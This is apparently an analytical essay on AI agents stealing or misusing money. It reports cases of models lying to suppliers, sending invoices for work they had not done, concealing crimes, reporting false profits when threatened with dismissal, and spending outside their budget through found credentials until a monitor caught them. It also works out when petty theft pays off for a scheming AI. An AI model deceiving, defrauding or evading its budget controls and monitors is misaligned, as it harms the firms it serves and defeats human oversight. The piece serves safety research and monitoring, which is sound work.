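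All this assumes the AI judges the risk correctly. If it thinks the chance of exposure is 5% when it is really 30%, it will steal for a gain of six when it should steal only for a gain of at least 43. METR found weak strategic judgement in AI companies' agents, so many of the AIs that try petty theft may be those that have misjudged the risk, and people would have a good chance of catching them.

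### AIs with less to lose

What an AI has to lose also depends on its future. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later. In the most common version of this scenario, the AI performs well so that training won't change its goals ("goal-guarding"), while watching for opportunities to escape or turn against its developers.

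If a goal-guarding AI's theft were exposed, its developers would probably retrain it, which is what it behaved well to avoid. L is therefore high, and a small theft looks foolish. But the AI has less to lose if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it however it behaves. If it sees only a 10% chance of keeping both its goals and its position, L falls from 100 to 10. At a 5% risk of exposure, the theft then needs to be worth only 0.53.

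Carlsmith also discusses an argument, which he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace, that good behaviour might not protect an AI's goals. An AI that performs well in training to gain power later will behave the same way whatever its final goal is. Training would then do nothing to preserve that particular goal, and the goal might drift. An AI that understood this would have less reason to be patient.

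Expecting replacement can also lower V. Money in a cryptocurrency wallet is no use to an AI that has stopped running, unless somebody who shares its aims can spend it. An AI facing retraining would therefore have little use for savings and would want something that outlasts it, such as a copy running elsewhere.

Frequent replacement encourages theft mainly when an AI expects the next model to have different aims. Carlsmith considers the possibility that different AIs have similar motivations by default. If the next model will have the same aims, an AI loses little by being replaced, because its successor inherits its budget and access. A theft could jeopardize this by leading the developer to change how it trains the successor.

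*Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers a little evidence that models behave worse when they have something to lose by being honest. The researchers gave four models the job of financial manager and told them that they would be dismissed if losses continued and that their work might not be fully monitored. All four reported the company's results correctly for two profitable years but sometimes reported a false profit for three years of losses.

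The researchers ran each model only five times, which is too few for reliable rates, and the models date from 2025. The experiment also concerns an AI trying to keep its position, but the incentive to steal is strongest for an AI that has given up on keeping it. In a more relevant test, researchers would tell some models that their replacement was certain and others that good work could prevent it, then compare how often each group took money.

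### Who gains when models misbehave

Models entrusted with money often break rules, but usually to do the job people gave them. On Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 made up a previous supplier's prices by multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the model had the true price in front of it or had reasoned about making up a price.

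Keeping goods without paying for them is close to theft, but the gain went to the vending business, whose bank balance was the only measure of the model's success. Models also differ greatly in such conduct. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games it played against rivals, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and refused each time. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied.

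The pattern also holds with real money. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8, one of Bottleneck Labs' seven models, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. The lab immediately cancelled the invoices. This was attempted fraud by ordinary standards, but the prompt had told the model to make as much money as possible.

Models will also cover up other people's crimes to help their employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that were instructed to protect a company's profits. Twelve helped conceal fraud and violence in at least half of the runs, and seven did so in every run. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. The researchers designed the scenario to bring out such behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it would happen in an ordinary office. But the results do suggest that a dishonest manager could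 get an AI to help hide a crime, which may be a more immediate danger to a firm's money than an AI pursuing its own goals.

The clearest recent case of unauthorised spending comes from *RSIGym* (2026), in which AI agents had a fixed budget, usually $500, to improve a smaller model. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model account, which the researchers paid for separately. It wrote scripts to check whether requests through that account counted against its budget, and found that they didn't. It made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06, before a second AI monitoring the run reported it and the researchers stopped the experiment.

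Opus 5 completed 13 other runs in the same study, so this behaviour was the exception. The requests were also presumably meant to help with the assigned research. But the agent tested whether its spending would count against its limit and carried on after learning that it wouldn't.

| Case | What the models controlled | Misconduct | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs, September 2026 | $500, simulated | Lies to suppliers, unpaid goods kept | The vending business |
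| Bottleneck Labs | $300 each, real | Invoices for work not done | The model's business |
| *I must delete the evidence* | A simulated company's records | Concealing crimes | The company |
| *Survive at All Costs* | A simulated company's accounts | False profits | Possibly the model, by keeping its job |
| *RSIGym* | $500, real | $0.06 spent outside the budget | The assigned research |
| *Let It Flow* | Processors for training, real | Mining cryptocurrency | Unclear |

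Of these cases, ROME's mining comes closest to an AI taking resources for its own ends, although the agent had no known use for the proceeds. No model in these cases is known to have set money aside for itself.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of these tests gave the models a goal that extra money would serve. If a model's only task is to increase a bank balance, it has little reason to move money out of the account. A proper test of embezzlement would give the model a job it could finish without the money, and a chance to send some of the money where only a later copy of itself could use it. The test would need many runs, because a rate of one in 1,000 could matter a great deal if thousands of firms used the model.

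### Small theft as a warning sign

People would have good reason to care about a small theft even if the money bought nothing. The theft could be strong evidence that the AI would break rules to pursue aims nobody gave it, even if it was weak evidence that the AI was seeking power.

Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that a model has aims of its own for which it would steal. If it does, they have a 20% chance of catching it diverting money within a year. If it doesn't, they still have a 1% chance of seeing something that looks the same, because of a bug, a trick by an outsider or excessive zeal about a task. By Bayes' rule, the probability after such an event is

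**(0.01 × 0.20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 17%**

If investigators could rule out most innocent explanations, cutting the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.1%, the probability would be 67%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on the size of the theft. A $40 payment can be as informative as a $40,000 one if investigators can find out why the AI made it.

A year without theft would be much weaker evidence. On the same figures, it would lower the probability only from 1% to about 0.8%. A patient AI with a large budget would leave small sums alone, so an honest record with small sums is poor evidence of how it would behave when the stakes are higher.

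To learn why an AI took the money, investigators would need to know where the money went and whether spending it helped with the task. They could also check whether the AI hid the payment and whether other copies did the same in unrelated jobs. One explained theft by an AI is evidence about every copy of the model, whereas an employer who catches a clerk stealing $40 learns only about that clerk.

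The *RSIGym* case also shows that people can catch a theft far too small for any accountant to notice. The budget records showed nothing wrong, because the requests bypassed them. The monitoring AI found the problem by reading what the agent was doing, a check that works the same way whether the sum is six cents or $6 million. A company that relies only on its accounts would miss the theft and the warning it gives about the agent's behavior.

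According to *Let It Flow*, ROME's developers searched the logs of their whole dataset for other unsafe behaviour before writing their new training examples. They grouped what they found into problems of security, obedience to limits and honesty.

A model trained against the misconduct that people catch may learn not to steal, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of theft that people notice. Its behavior would look the same either way for a while. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping a few monitoring methods out of training and using them only to check the trained model.
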